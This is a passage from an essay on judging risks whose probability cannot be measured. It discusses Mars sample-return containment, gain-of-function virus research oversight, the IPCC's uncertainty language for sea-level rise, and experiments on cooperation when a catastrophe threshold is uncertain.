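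A likely flaw of this kind is leaving out human actions. The 2012 group's remit did not include human factors, yet it judged that the most likely cause of a release was human error or a deliberate act after the samples reached the laboratory. A calculation that covered only the spacecraft would miss that cause. The one-in-a-million figure seems useful as a design target, because engineers have to look for weak points to meet it, but I would be wary of anyone who quoted it as the actual chance of a leak.

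### Declaring a sample safe

Samples can also leave the laboratory on purpose, once scientists decide they are harmless. The 2009 committee warned that life in rock can be patchy at microscopic scales, so a test on one fragment could miss organisms in the next. COSPAR doubts that any universal test for biological hazards would be credible before scientists have examined the samples for signs of life.

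The same arithmetic gives a much weaker upper limit here. If the tests would miss a living organism one time in 1,000, the chance of wrongly clearing a sample that contains one is at most one in 1,000, however good the container is. A team assembled by NASA and ESA has worked on this problem. *Sample Return* (2026) describes the team's proposed test protocol and a statistical framework for deciding when samples may be safe to release.

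### The meteorite argument

Some people think precautions for returned samples are unnecessary because asteroid impacts already blast rocks off Mars that land on Earth as meteorites. *The Potential for Large-Scale Effects*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, estimates very roughly that five Martian meteorites heavier than half a kilogram arrive each year. Nobody has linked any of them to harm in modern times.

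Microbes might survive the trip from Mars to Earth inside a meteorite. Some Martian meteorites show little shock damage, and passing through the atmosphere heats only their outer few millimetres. The meteorites in collections spent between 350,000 and 16 million years in space, but models suggest that 0.01 percent of the ejected material reaches Earth within 100 years. Even *E. coli*, which is fairly sensitive to radiation, could last 6 million years inside a rock.

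The committee still rejected the argument. Nobody knows whether a Martian organism could survive being blasted off the planet, and nobody can rule out that meteorites caused harm in the distant past. A mission would also carry its samples home in protective containers in less than a year, so any organisms in them would be much more likely to arrive alive.

That last reply seems the strongest, because meteorites are evidence only about organisms tough enough to travel in them, and a spacecraft could deliver more delicate ones. The meteorite argument does have some force, since the hardier Martian life is, the more likely it is to have reached the Earth already. COSPAR accepts a version of it for asteroids, comets and icy worlds, and allows unrestricted returns if equivalent material already reaches the Earth naturally, but it doesn't extend this exemption to Mars.

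The dispute resurfaced over NASA's environmental impact statement for the mission. *So many serious mistakes in NASA's Environmental Impact Statement*, a self-published critique on Science 2.0, accuses NASA of contradicting the 2009 report. It compares the precautions to a smoke alarm, which people install even though a fire is unlikely.

### Where the missions stand

NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting samples on Mars, but NASA has no funded mission to fetch them. *Planning Considerations Related to Contamination Control* (2025) still described the joint campaign with ESA as "proposed". In January 2026, the US Congress declined to support the existing programme, whose estimated cost had reached as much as $11 billion.

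China may therefore be the first to return samples from Mars. It has announced plans to launch the Tianwen-3 mission in about 2028 and bring back at least 500 grams of material in about 2031. COSPAR's policy classes that return as restricted, and Chinese space officials sit on the panel that maintains the policy. But the policy is voluntary and doesn't include the one-in-a-million limit in ESA's standard, so China would have to decide for itself how small the chance of release must be.

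## Gain-of-function research on potential pandemic viruses

When the US government wanted to know how likely a laboratory accident with a dangerous virus was, its contractor could not say, largely because nobody had kept count of past accidents. The likelihood should be easier to estimate than that of Martian life, since people have worked with such viruses for decades and some have caught them.

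Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new trait or strengthen an existing one. The technique is routine in microbiology, according to *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft by a working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. Most such studies raise no serious safety concerns. The dispute is about a small subset that could give a virus the ability to start a pandemic. Scientists who do this work hope to learn which natural strains might become dangerous and to help develop vaccines.

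### The 2014 pause

The controversy began in late 2011 over two studies that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. Influenza researchers voluntarily suspended some of this work in 2012.

Two years later, several accidents at federal laboratories revived the concern. Haines and Gronvall (2023), in *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, describe how a faulty procedure exposed 75 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to anthrax, though none fell ill. Forgotten vials of smallpox also turned up in a cold room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). None of the accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but in October 2014 the government paused new funding for some of those experiments. The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated"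 to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route.

The default was therefore to withhold new funding while the government studied the risk. According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific, the firm that assessed the research for the government, said that many researchers had stopped work without knowing whether the pause applied to them.

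### A ratio instead of a probability

NIH hired Gryphon to assess the risks and benefits. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, two members of the team, explain that the firm was asked for the absolute risk of a laboratory accident but could provide only a relative one. An absolute risk is the chance that something happens, such as one pandemic per million years of laboratory work. A relative risk is how many times riskier one activity is than another.

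A relative risk can be calculated even when an important probability is missing. The expected number of deaths from accidents in one laboratory in one year is roughly

chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

Suppose a modified virus is five times as likely as its natural relative to spread from an infected worker, and would kill twice as many people if it did. If researchers handle both viruses the same way, they are equally likely to be infected with either. The modified virus is therefore ten times as risky, whether the laboratory has an infection every year or every thousand years.

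Gryphon's main result compared risks. It concluded that a modified flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of those infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. But a ratio doesn't show whether the baseline activity is itself acceptable. Gryphon often used the 1918 strain as its baseline for pandemic flu, and a modified virus no worse than that strain could still be terrible. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2016) record that Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, made this objection when the board discussed the results.

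Gryphon's slides from the same meeting, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), described the comparison as the study's design. A year later, Ritterson and Casagrande wrote that they had to use the comparison because data were missing.

### What nobody had counted

Gryphon found that human error was the largest source of risk. In its scenarios for an airborne release, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. Yet Ritterson and Casagrande found only one set of human-error measurements from biological laboratories, and the study they cite for it is about animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For most mistakes they used rates from aerospace and nuclear power, which have studied human error for decades. Those rates may not apply well to a laboratory where a student is learning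 a new technique.

The United States had no standard, comprehensive system for reporting accidents and near misses in high-containment laboratories, and the government apparently did not know how many of these laboratories were operating.

Gryphon did attempt an absolute estimate. It knew of no infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of which worked on seasonal flu. It didn't trust this record, so it considered a range of zero to ten infections and, for one calculation, assumed that three had gone unreported.

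### Klotz's calculation

In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (2015), Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation worked out what this guess implied for bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Klotz had less than a month to respond to the report, which was about a thousand pages long, and took most of the numbers from Gryphon.

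Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years (100 laboratories for 20 years) give a yearly chance of 0.0015 per laboratory. Gryphon's figures suggested that a laboratory with the stricter precautions used for SARS would have about 0.03 times as many infections, which brings the chance down to 0.000045. Gryphon put the chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic at 0.4 percent. Klotz assumed that the pandemic would infect a quarter of the world's 7.3 billion people and kill 5 percent of them, or about 91 million. The expected deaths per laboratory per year are therefore

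0.000045 × 0.004 × 91,250,000 ≈ 16.4

The last two factors multiply to 365,000, so once they are fixed, the answer depends entirely on the yearly chance of an infection. Gryphon's own range gives very different results:

| Infections assumed in 2,000 laboratory-years | Yearly chance of infection under SARS precautions | Expected deaths per laboratory per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.000015 | 5.5 |
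| 3 | 0.000045 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 0.00015 | 54.8 |

Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 16 people a year, and he wanted a ban on making or studying live versions of these viruses. If there are zero infections, the same calculation gives no reason for a ban.

Under the rule of thumb used earlier for Mars containers, if there really were no infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, an analyst could be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of infection in a laboratory was below about 3/2,000. Gryphon assumed the same rate, which is therefore a pessimistic guess if the record is accurate. Klotz thought it was too low, because a researcher with mild flu may not notice it or may assume that it came from outside the laboratory.

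Klotz also disliked Gryphon's habit of reporting how many years would pass between pandemics, which can make a risk look negligible. On the figures above, one laboratory would start a pandemic about once in 5.6 million years, which sounds much safer than 16 deaths a year. (Klotz's own interval for ten laboratories, 55,600 years, should be about 556,000, because it treats a ten-year research programme as a single year.)

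Rocco Casagrande, who led the Gryphon study, told the board that the absolute estimates were its weakest part and shouldn't be the basis for policy. Casagrande said it would be better to decide what level of risk was acceptable. That advice is hard to follow because, without an absolute estimate, nobody could tell whether a laboratory met the chosen level.

### Unmeasured or unmeasurable?

Ritterson and Casagrande called the missing data "theoretically acquirable" and thought $5 million a year for research and tracking would make a real difference. They complained that the lack of absolute numbers had left the acceptable baseline unsettled, which distracted people from the policy questions.

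They were right that accident rates can be measured, because Canada already measures some of them. Its licensed laboratories have had to report exposures to human pathogens to a national system since December 2015. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier et al., 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposures under 1,052 active licences, or 67.5 per 1,000 licences. Human factors, such as lapses of concentration or cutting corners, contributed to 62 percent of the exposures. One exposure led to a confirmed infection and two more led to suspected infections.

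That is one to three infections per 1,000 licences a year, a range which includes Gryphon's guess of 1.5 per 1,000 for seasonal flu laboratories. The match may be a coincidence, because the Canadian infections involved bacteria, two of the three were in the hospital sector, and a licence isn't the same as a laboratory. A longer record could still narrow the range in Klotz's table considerably.

Other parts of the calculation would stay uncertain. Klotz suspected that the chance of an infection leading to a pandemic was 50 times higher than Gryphon's figure, because one infected researcher could start a pandemic without first causing a separate local outbreak. The fatality rate might be 60 percent, as the World Health Organization had found for natural H5N1, rather than 5 percent. Together these changes would multiply the expected deaths by 600, from about 16 to nearly 10,000 per laboratory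 per year, even with the same accident rate. Better epidemiology might settle the chance of a pandemic, but the fatality rate is for a virus that has never infected anyone, and Casagrande warned that animal experiments can't be translated into predictions about human epidemics.

The risk of deliberate release is even harder to quantify. Gryphon judged that thefts and other security breaches posed at least as much risk as accidents, but their frequency depends on what people decide to do, as it did at Diablo Canyon. "Unquantifiable" therefore covers two situations here. Nobody had measured the accident rate, though they could have, while thefts may have no stable rate to measure. An agency that uses the same word for both can easily neglect research on accident rates.

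### The database that was never built

Ritterson and Casagrande's main proposed remedy was a national database of accidents and near misses. They modelled it on the no-fault system that US aviation set up after a 1974 crash near Washington killed 92 people. Another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but its warning had not reached the rest of the industry.

GAO's *Biological Laboratories* (2010), a report by the US government's auditors, had already pointed out that no safety reporting system covered all biological laboratories. In May 2016 the biosecurity board recommended that the government "consider developing" a system to collect incident data. The White House guidance that followed in January 2017 did not include this recommendation. Six years later, Haines and Gronvall found that the government had still not created an anonymous, no-fault system even for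 the laboratories that handle its most tightly regulated pathogens. Those laboratories must report releases and losses, but because the reports go to their regulator, they have less reason to volunteer a near miss.

In August 2026, NIH proposed something closer to what Gryphon wanted. Under the draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), institutions with NIH funding would report incidents on a standard form. According to a summary of the changes from NIH (2026), they would send reports of the more serious incidents to the agency and post all reports on their own public websites. The summary doesn't mention a central database. Someone could assemble one from the websites, but to calculate an accident rate they would also need to know how many people did the same work without an accident. The draft was open for comment until October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after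 NIH published a final version.

### Due caution or costly delay

Scientists disagreed sharply about the pause at the board's meeting in January 2016. Inglesby opposed experiments with viruses whose release could start a deadly pandemic, unless the work offered some extraordinary benefit. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, thought Gryphon had understated the risks, and that even the risks it estimated were too high to justify the work. He also argued that safer methods existed, that rich countries would get most of the benefits while everyone shared the danger, and that many claims of unique benefits came from people who did the research.

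Fouchier replied that the absolute risk was hypothetical, since nobody had recorded an infection with the relevant viruses, and that Gryphon had ignored the extra precautions in laboratories like his. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, worried about how abandoning the research would affect young scientists' careers. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, who later co-wrote the review of unfinished biosafety reforms, called the precautionary approach short-sighted because it paralyses decisions and gives up future public health benefits.

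Some of those benefits were substantial. Gryphon found that gain-of-function methods were then the only effective way to develop enough good seasonal flu vaccine. This finding is a strong argument against a broad pause, but a weaker one for the experiments that worried Lipsitch and Inglesby, which were meant to create new pandemic viruses. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at NIH, noted that the assessment also didn't examine the consequences of the pause itself. People who objected to the delay therefore had no figure for the harm it did, and there was no reliable figure for the danger of the research either.

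In May 2016 the board recommended extra review for research that experts could reasonably anticipate would create a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. To be funded, a project would have to meet eight conditions, including that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work as well. The board accepted that some studies shouldn't go ahead but declined to list them.

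The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review procedure along these lines, although the gaps in the accident data remained.

### From "reasonably anticipated" to "substantial risk"

US policy has gone on using words where a probability might have been:

| Policy | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | "reasonably anticipated" to enhance flu, SARS or MERS viruses | No new federal funding |
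| 2017 framework | "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Extra review before funding |
| 2024 policy | "reasonably anticipated" to have listed dangerous outcomes | Review by the institution and, for the riskiest work, the government |
| May 2025 executive order | Seeks or achieves listed outcomes, with possible significant consequences for society | Suspension of federal funding |
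| July 2026 policy | "substantial risk of achieving" listed outcomes | Ban on federal funding |
| July 2026 policy | "could potentially result" in those outcomes | Review before funding |

These tests mostly depend on how likely an experiment is to produce a more dangerous organism, which virologists can judge reasonably well. They leave out how likely the organism is to escape. Classifying a project no longer requires the figure that Gryphon lacked, so a very safe laboratory and a careless one can face the same restriction.

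*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments on biological agents if the experiments seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could also have significant negative consequences for society. It calls this a "risk-based approach". Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" in almost the same words.

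Neither "substantial" nor "non-trivial" has a number attached, unlike the verbal terms on the European Food Safety Authority's scale. Two virologists could agree that an experiment had a 1 in 200 chance of making a virus more transmissible and still disagree about whether it needed a review. A fixed figure would be a problem too, because researchers could shade their estimates to stay below it, but a few worked examples would help.

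The burden of proof is now largely on the researcher, who must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If a project already under way may meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such research can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. With penalties like these and no clear boundary, some scientists will probably avoid permitted work too, as Ritterson said they did during the pause.

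A project in the review category can go ahead if an independent body is satisfied that it will not become dangerous gain-of-function research, usually because the researchers have changed the experiment. Better containment alone would not make a banned project permissible. The policy says in a footnote that benefits for vaccines and treatments should be weighed against the possible harm, but doesn't explain how this fits with the ban. It does not restrict purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, although the White House will monitor the use of AI in biology. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body is operating. The deadlines for these steps run from October 2026 to January 2027.

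The old disagreement has continued under the new policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of this research, welcomed the ban and the separate review for uncertain cases. The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping such broad categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of "taking the risk" of a prohibition (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

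## How the climate panel reports what it cannot quantify

US policy on virus research does not give a number for "non-trivial likelihood". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of 195 governments that assesses climate research, has assigned percentages to such phrases since 2001. It uses other terms for findings that don't support a percentage. The IPCC is not a regulator, so its labels can't stop or delay an activity, but they affect whether a danger appears in the headline figures that coastal engineers use, beside those figures, or only in the notes.

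### Two scales

The volunteer scientists who write the reports follow rules that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). The first scale, likelihood, puts probabilities into words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
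| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also write "extremely likely" (95–100 percent) or "extremely unlikely" (0–5 percent). The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely.

The second scale, confidence, describes how well a finding is supported. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence.

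The IPCC now distinguishes confidence from probability. If an outcome is likely, its opposite must be unlikely, but a low-confidence finding doesn't imply high confidence in the opposite. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues explain in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* that such a finding is still the best statement scientists can make, though new discoveries could easily change it. The IPCC used to mix the two ideas, and its guidance from 2000 defined "medium confidence" as a probability of 33 to 67 percent.

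What authors may report depends on how much they know:

| What authors know about a quantity | What they report |
|---|---|
| Very little, perhaps not even whether it will rise or fall | Ratings of evidence and agreement only |
| Its direction or order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| A probability | A likelihood, which should have high or very high confidence behind it |
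| A full probability distribution | The distribution, on the same condition |

Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. This rules out assigning even odds out of ignorance, as Knight did for an urn of unknown composition. The guidance also reserves low-confidence findings for "areas of major concern", so a report can include a possible catastrophe on evidence that would be too weak to include a minor effect.

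### What readers make of "very likely"

In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC defines them. They showed volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the IPCC meant. The volunteers gave answers closer to 50 percent than the IPCC's definitions, taking "very likely" to mean well under 90 percent and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10 percent. Their answers also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change.

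A larger study in 2014, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the official meanings when the percentages appeared in the sentence, next to the words. (Experts slip too. Lempert and most of the co-authors have written for the IPCC, yet one passage of their paper gives the "likely range" as 33 to 66 percent, which is the definition of "about as likely as not".)

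This misreading doesn't consistently favour either caution or delay. It leads readers to underestimate the danger when severe warming is called "very likely" and to overestimate it when a disaster is called "very unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that readers may interpret a term differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. Budescu's experiments measured how people interpreted the terms and didn't ask them to choose a policy. They tested only the likelihood terms, so they provide little evidence about how people understand "low confidence" or "cannot be ruled out", the phrases the IPCC uses for some of the worst possibilities.

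### Leaving the ice out

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending partly on emissions. These figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but the models of the time couldn't reproduce this, and the IPCC found too little published research to quantify it.

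The panel labelled its range for sea-level rise as excluding rapid changes in ice flow. It calculated that the upper figures would increase by 10 to 20 centimetres if the extra flow grew in proportion to warming, but said it could not exclude larger values. It also said that it understood the ice too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound for the total rise.

The range itself looked like good news because its maximum was 59 centimetres, compared with 88 in the previous report, from 2001. Much of the difference came from how the two reports handled uncertainty. Leaving out the extra ice flow had the same effect on the total as setting it to zero, as with the carbon dioxide that US officials left out of their fuel economy calculation.

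A planner who used only the headline range would have treated 59 centimetres as close to the worst case. Governments with the money and expertise to do so commissioned their own figures. A Dutch committee on flood protection adopted a high-end range of 65 to 130 centimetres by 2100, and in 2009 British scientists published an extreme scenario of 93 to 190 centimetres for testing flood defences. A poorer coastal country would have found this harder.

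### Putting it back, with low confidence

The 2021 report kept a range for the processes that scientists understood reasonably well and put a separate figure for rapid ice loss next to it. The two reports compare as follows for their highest emissions scenarios, although they measure the rise from slightly different starting dates:

| | 2007 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main range | 26–59 cm by the 2090s | 63–101 cm by 2100 |
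| Rapid ice loss | Outside the range, with an illustration of 10–20 cm more | Separate figure approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 |
| Status of higher values | Not excluded, no upper bound | Low confidence, but "cannot be ruled out" |

Both reports therefore contained a cannot-rule-out finding, a formal conclusion that the evidence does not exclude a danger. Only the 2021 finding came with a number, which the IPCC printed in the summary for policymakers and in its main charts.

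The main range is "likely" in the technical sense, meaning that the true value has at least a 66 percent chance of falling inside it. Up to a third of the probability lies outside the range, with about half of that above the top if it splits evenly. An engineer who builds for 101 centimetres, the top of the range under very high emissions, therefore accepts a chance of up to roughly one in six of building too low, not counting the collapse of an ice sheet. The IPCC also had only medium confidence in this range, and it said so explicitly because its guidance normally requires high confidence for stating a likelihood.

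The higher figure covers several ways in which ice could disappear faster than most models predict. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock that is below sea level and slopes down inland. As the edge retreats, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster and causes more retreat. Floating ice shelves hold some of this ice back. If they broke up, they might expose ice cliffs tall enough to collapse under their own weight. The IPCC based its projections of these processes on a formal survey of ice experts and on a model that included cliff collapse.

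The IPCC attributed the missing probability to "deep uncertainty", a term it first defined in the glossary of this round of reports. The definition covers missing or disputed probabilities, disagreement about how the system works, and disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes. Disagreement about values includes what Stirling calls ambiguity, which even a perfect model of the ice couldn't remove.

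### A misleading name

The IPCC describes dangers it cannot quantify in storylines, which are accounts of how events could plausibly unfold, with no probability attached. The ice-sheet storyline belongs to the category of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, which covers potentially severe outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known".

That definition combines two different situations. One storyline in the 2021 report describes warming beyond the top of the very likely range. Farber quotes the IPCC's judgement that such warming is "by definition extremely unlikely" but that nobody can rule it out. Scientists had at least a rough probability for that warming but none for the rapid loss of polar ice, which Lempert and colleagues more accurately describe as having "unknown likelihood".

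The IPCC uses "low-likelihood" both for outcomes it judges improbable and for outcomes whose probability is not well known, such as ice-sheet collapse. The label implies that collapse is improbable, which the IPCC was not in a position to say. The European Food Safety Authority's rules on wording would forbid the label in this case.

### Planning without the probability

Planners can use the high-end figure to find out when their plans would fail. Suppose a barrier protects a city against 1 metre of sea-level rise, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. The city must decide on a replacement by 2070 if the sea reaches that level in 2100, or by 2050 if rapid ice loss brings the date forward to 2080. Either way, it makes sense to keep land free for a new barrier and to watch the ice for signs of the faster case. The city can work this out without knowing how likely the earlier date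 is.

Flood managers in the Netherlands and New Zealand already plan this way, using an approach researchers call adaptive pathways. To support such planning, the 2021 report presented some of its projections in a new form, as the range of years in which the sea might reach a given height. The IPCC's companion report on adaptation then used the high-end figures to test possible measures for coastal cities.

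Sometimes a likelihood term is too vague to guide a decision. Lempert and colleagues give the example of an extreme rainstorm that scientists call "extremely unlikely", which could mean a probability of 1 percent or 5 percent. If flood managers would respond differently to those two probabilities, they should treat the storm much as they would a danger with no assigned probability. The earlier licensing example raised the same problem.

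### Alarm without information?

One objection to the 2-metre figure is that it alarms people without helping them judge how worried to be. The figure assumes both very fast ice loss and very high emissions, and a headline can easily leave out both conditions. IPCC authors have generally declined to put probabilities on emissions scenarios, because emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. Farber, however, considers the highest scenario unlikely on current trends. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to check whether a storyline is internally consistent, or whether a set of storylines covers the full range of possibilities. A critic could reasonably ask why the IPCC chose 2 metres rather than 1.5 or 3.

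A 2024 study also weakened one of the arguments for the highest estimates. A team led by the glaciologist Mathieu Morlighem simulated the Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica and found that collapsing cliffs might not cause rapid retreat there this century, even if the glacier lost its ice shelf. Other causes of retreat remain.

The reply is that a planner can use a storyline without knowing its probability, as in the barrier example, and that leaving it out would also have misled people. The 2007 range had shown that omitting a process can easily produce a reassuring number. A storyline also identifies a mechanism, so scientists can look for early signs such as the break-up of ice shelves.

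This reply is convincing for decisions that a city can revise later, but weaker for a hospital or a power station, whose builders have to choose a site and a height now. To decide how much extra to pay for protection against 2 metres, they need some idea of how seriously to take that outcome, even if nobody can give it a probability.

### The next assessment

In early 2025, governments approved an outline for the physical science report of the IPCC's seventh assessment, which is now under way. The outline includes a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events. The researchers designing new scenarios for climate models, led by Detlef van Vuuren, have judged emissions as high as those in the top 2021 scenario to be implausible. A new high-end sea-level figure would therefore probably be based on lower emissions, which would address part of the objection.

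Lempert and colleagues want larger changes. They propose new guidance that separates how much scientists know from which kinds of strategy suit that state of knowledge. They would also reverse the order of work. At present, climate scientists produce projections, other authors assess the consequences, and a Synthesis Report then combines the results. Lempert and colleagues would outline the Synthesis Report first, together with policymakers, and then ask the scientists for the information it needs. The IPCC has moved a little in this direction by including sessions on the Synthesis Report in the meeting that planned the whole assessment (IPCC 2025).

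The confidence scale also requires authors to rate evidence and agreement, which they can't do properly if there are too many studies to read. Lempert and colleagues warn that the volume of research is making transparent assessment harder. The IPCC's background material for workshops on how it carries out assessments discusses systematic reviews and artificial intelligence (IPCC, 2026).

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

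Better estimates of the point at which an ice sheet becomes unstable might also affect whether countries cooperate to stay below it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea with 400 students in Germany, who played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip paid all ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

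An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. When the players knew the threshold, anyone who expected the others to pay had a good reason to pay too, since saving €6 would cost that player €15. In other versions of the game, a computerised spinning wheel chose the threshold or the size of the loss after everyone had paid:

| What the players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
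|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain and the loss was fixed, the players proposed an average target of 166 chips, pledged 158 in total and bought 77.

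The incentives explain why. Once a group has bought 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. For each player this is worth

0.01 × €15 + €0.05 = €0.20

so the chip is worth €2 to the group of ten. But an expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and gives that buyer only €0.20, so each player would rather let somebody else pay.

The experiment is good evidence that an uncertain threshold can cause delay when many parties share the benefits of acting and each can leave the cost to the others. It is much weaker evidence about a single regulator, because an agency that counted the benefits to all ten players would see €2 of benefit for €1 of cost and would buy the chip. The students also faced risk in the narrow sense, since they knew that every threshold between 100 and 200 was equally likely, whereas nobody can give countries comparable odds for West Antarctica.

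Slightly reducing uncertainty about the threshold doesn't seem to help. Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided catastrophe when the threshold lay between 135 and 165, or between 140 and 160. When the range was 145 to 155, four in ten groups avoided it.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a more realistic version in which the information improved partway through. In Australia, 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups knew that they had to contribute $120 in total to avoid catastrophe, while others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Ninety percent of the groups that knew the threshold reached $120, compared with 30 percent of those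 that didn't. Some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning halfway through. Forty percent reached $120 when the warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and 70 percent did when it narrowed the range to between $108 and $132. With only ten groups in each version, the improvement from 30 to 70 percent was not statistically significant. Even after the more precise warning, only two groups in ten contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this would have cost each player $22 out of $40.

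These results are a reason not to wait for better science before negotiating, because research would change how countries behave only if it located the threshold very precisely. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann et al., 2018) reached a similar conclusion with a theoretical model. In its game, waiting benefited players only if they knew when they had to contribute and could eliminate the danger by contributing.

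Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold. This evidence offers some support for the IPCC's 2021 decision to report the danger from the ice sheets even without a probability.

### Unknown odds at the Paris conference

Climate negotiators might still act cautiously if they dislike unknown probabilities as much as most people in Ellsberg's experiment do. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested 80 people from 49 countries, including 43 negotiators, at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Most of the others were campaigners or researchers. Each participant chose a colour and bet on drawing it from either Ellsberg's half-and-half urn or the one with an unknown mix. A correct bet could win €50, though only about one participant in 50 played for real money.

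Forty-six participants, or 57.5 percent, chose the known urn, 22 had no preference, and 12 preferred the unknown urn. Among 189 university students who took a similar test, 70 percent chose the known urn.

Berger and Bosetti also tested whether people avoid unknown odds because they are bad at arithmetic. They offered another urn that a coin toss would fill entirely with red balls or entirely with black ones, which gives the same even chance as the known urn. Of the 58 policymakers who weren't indifferent between the known and unknown urns, 24 correctly treated the coin-toss urn as equivalent to the known one, so a failure to combine two simple probabilities can't explain their preference. Only 15 of the 43 negotiators treated those two urns as equivalent, a smaller share than among the other participants, but negotiators were about as likely as the others to have a preference between known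 and unknown odds.

Another urn more closely resembled the situation in climate science. Two experts with excellent records disagreed about its contents, one saying that all the balls were red and the other that they were all black. About half of the policymakers preferred the known urn to this one.

Berger and Bosetti argue that taking such preferences into account would justify larger cuts in emissions. They base this conclusion on separate economic models, in which cutting emissions reduces people's exposure to a danger of unknown probability. The experiment did not ask participants to choose between climate policies. A dislike of unknown odds could also work against action when the remedy is the unfamiliar option. For instance, a minister might know what the existing sea wall can do but not whether a new method of removing carbon dioxide from the air will work.

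The same project asked policymakers at the conference how much warming they expected by 2100, before and after showing them forecasts from climate models. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, found that the policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. Their estimates moved further towards the forecasts if they saw the results of the individual models as well as the overall range.

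## AI companies' findings that a danger cannot be ruled out

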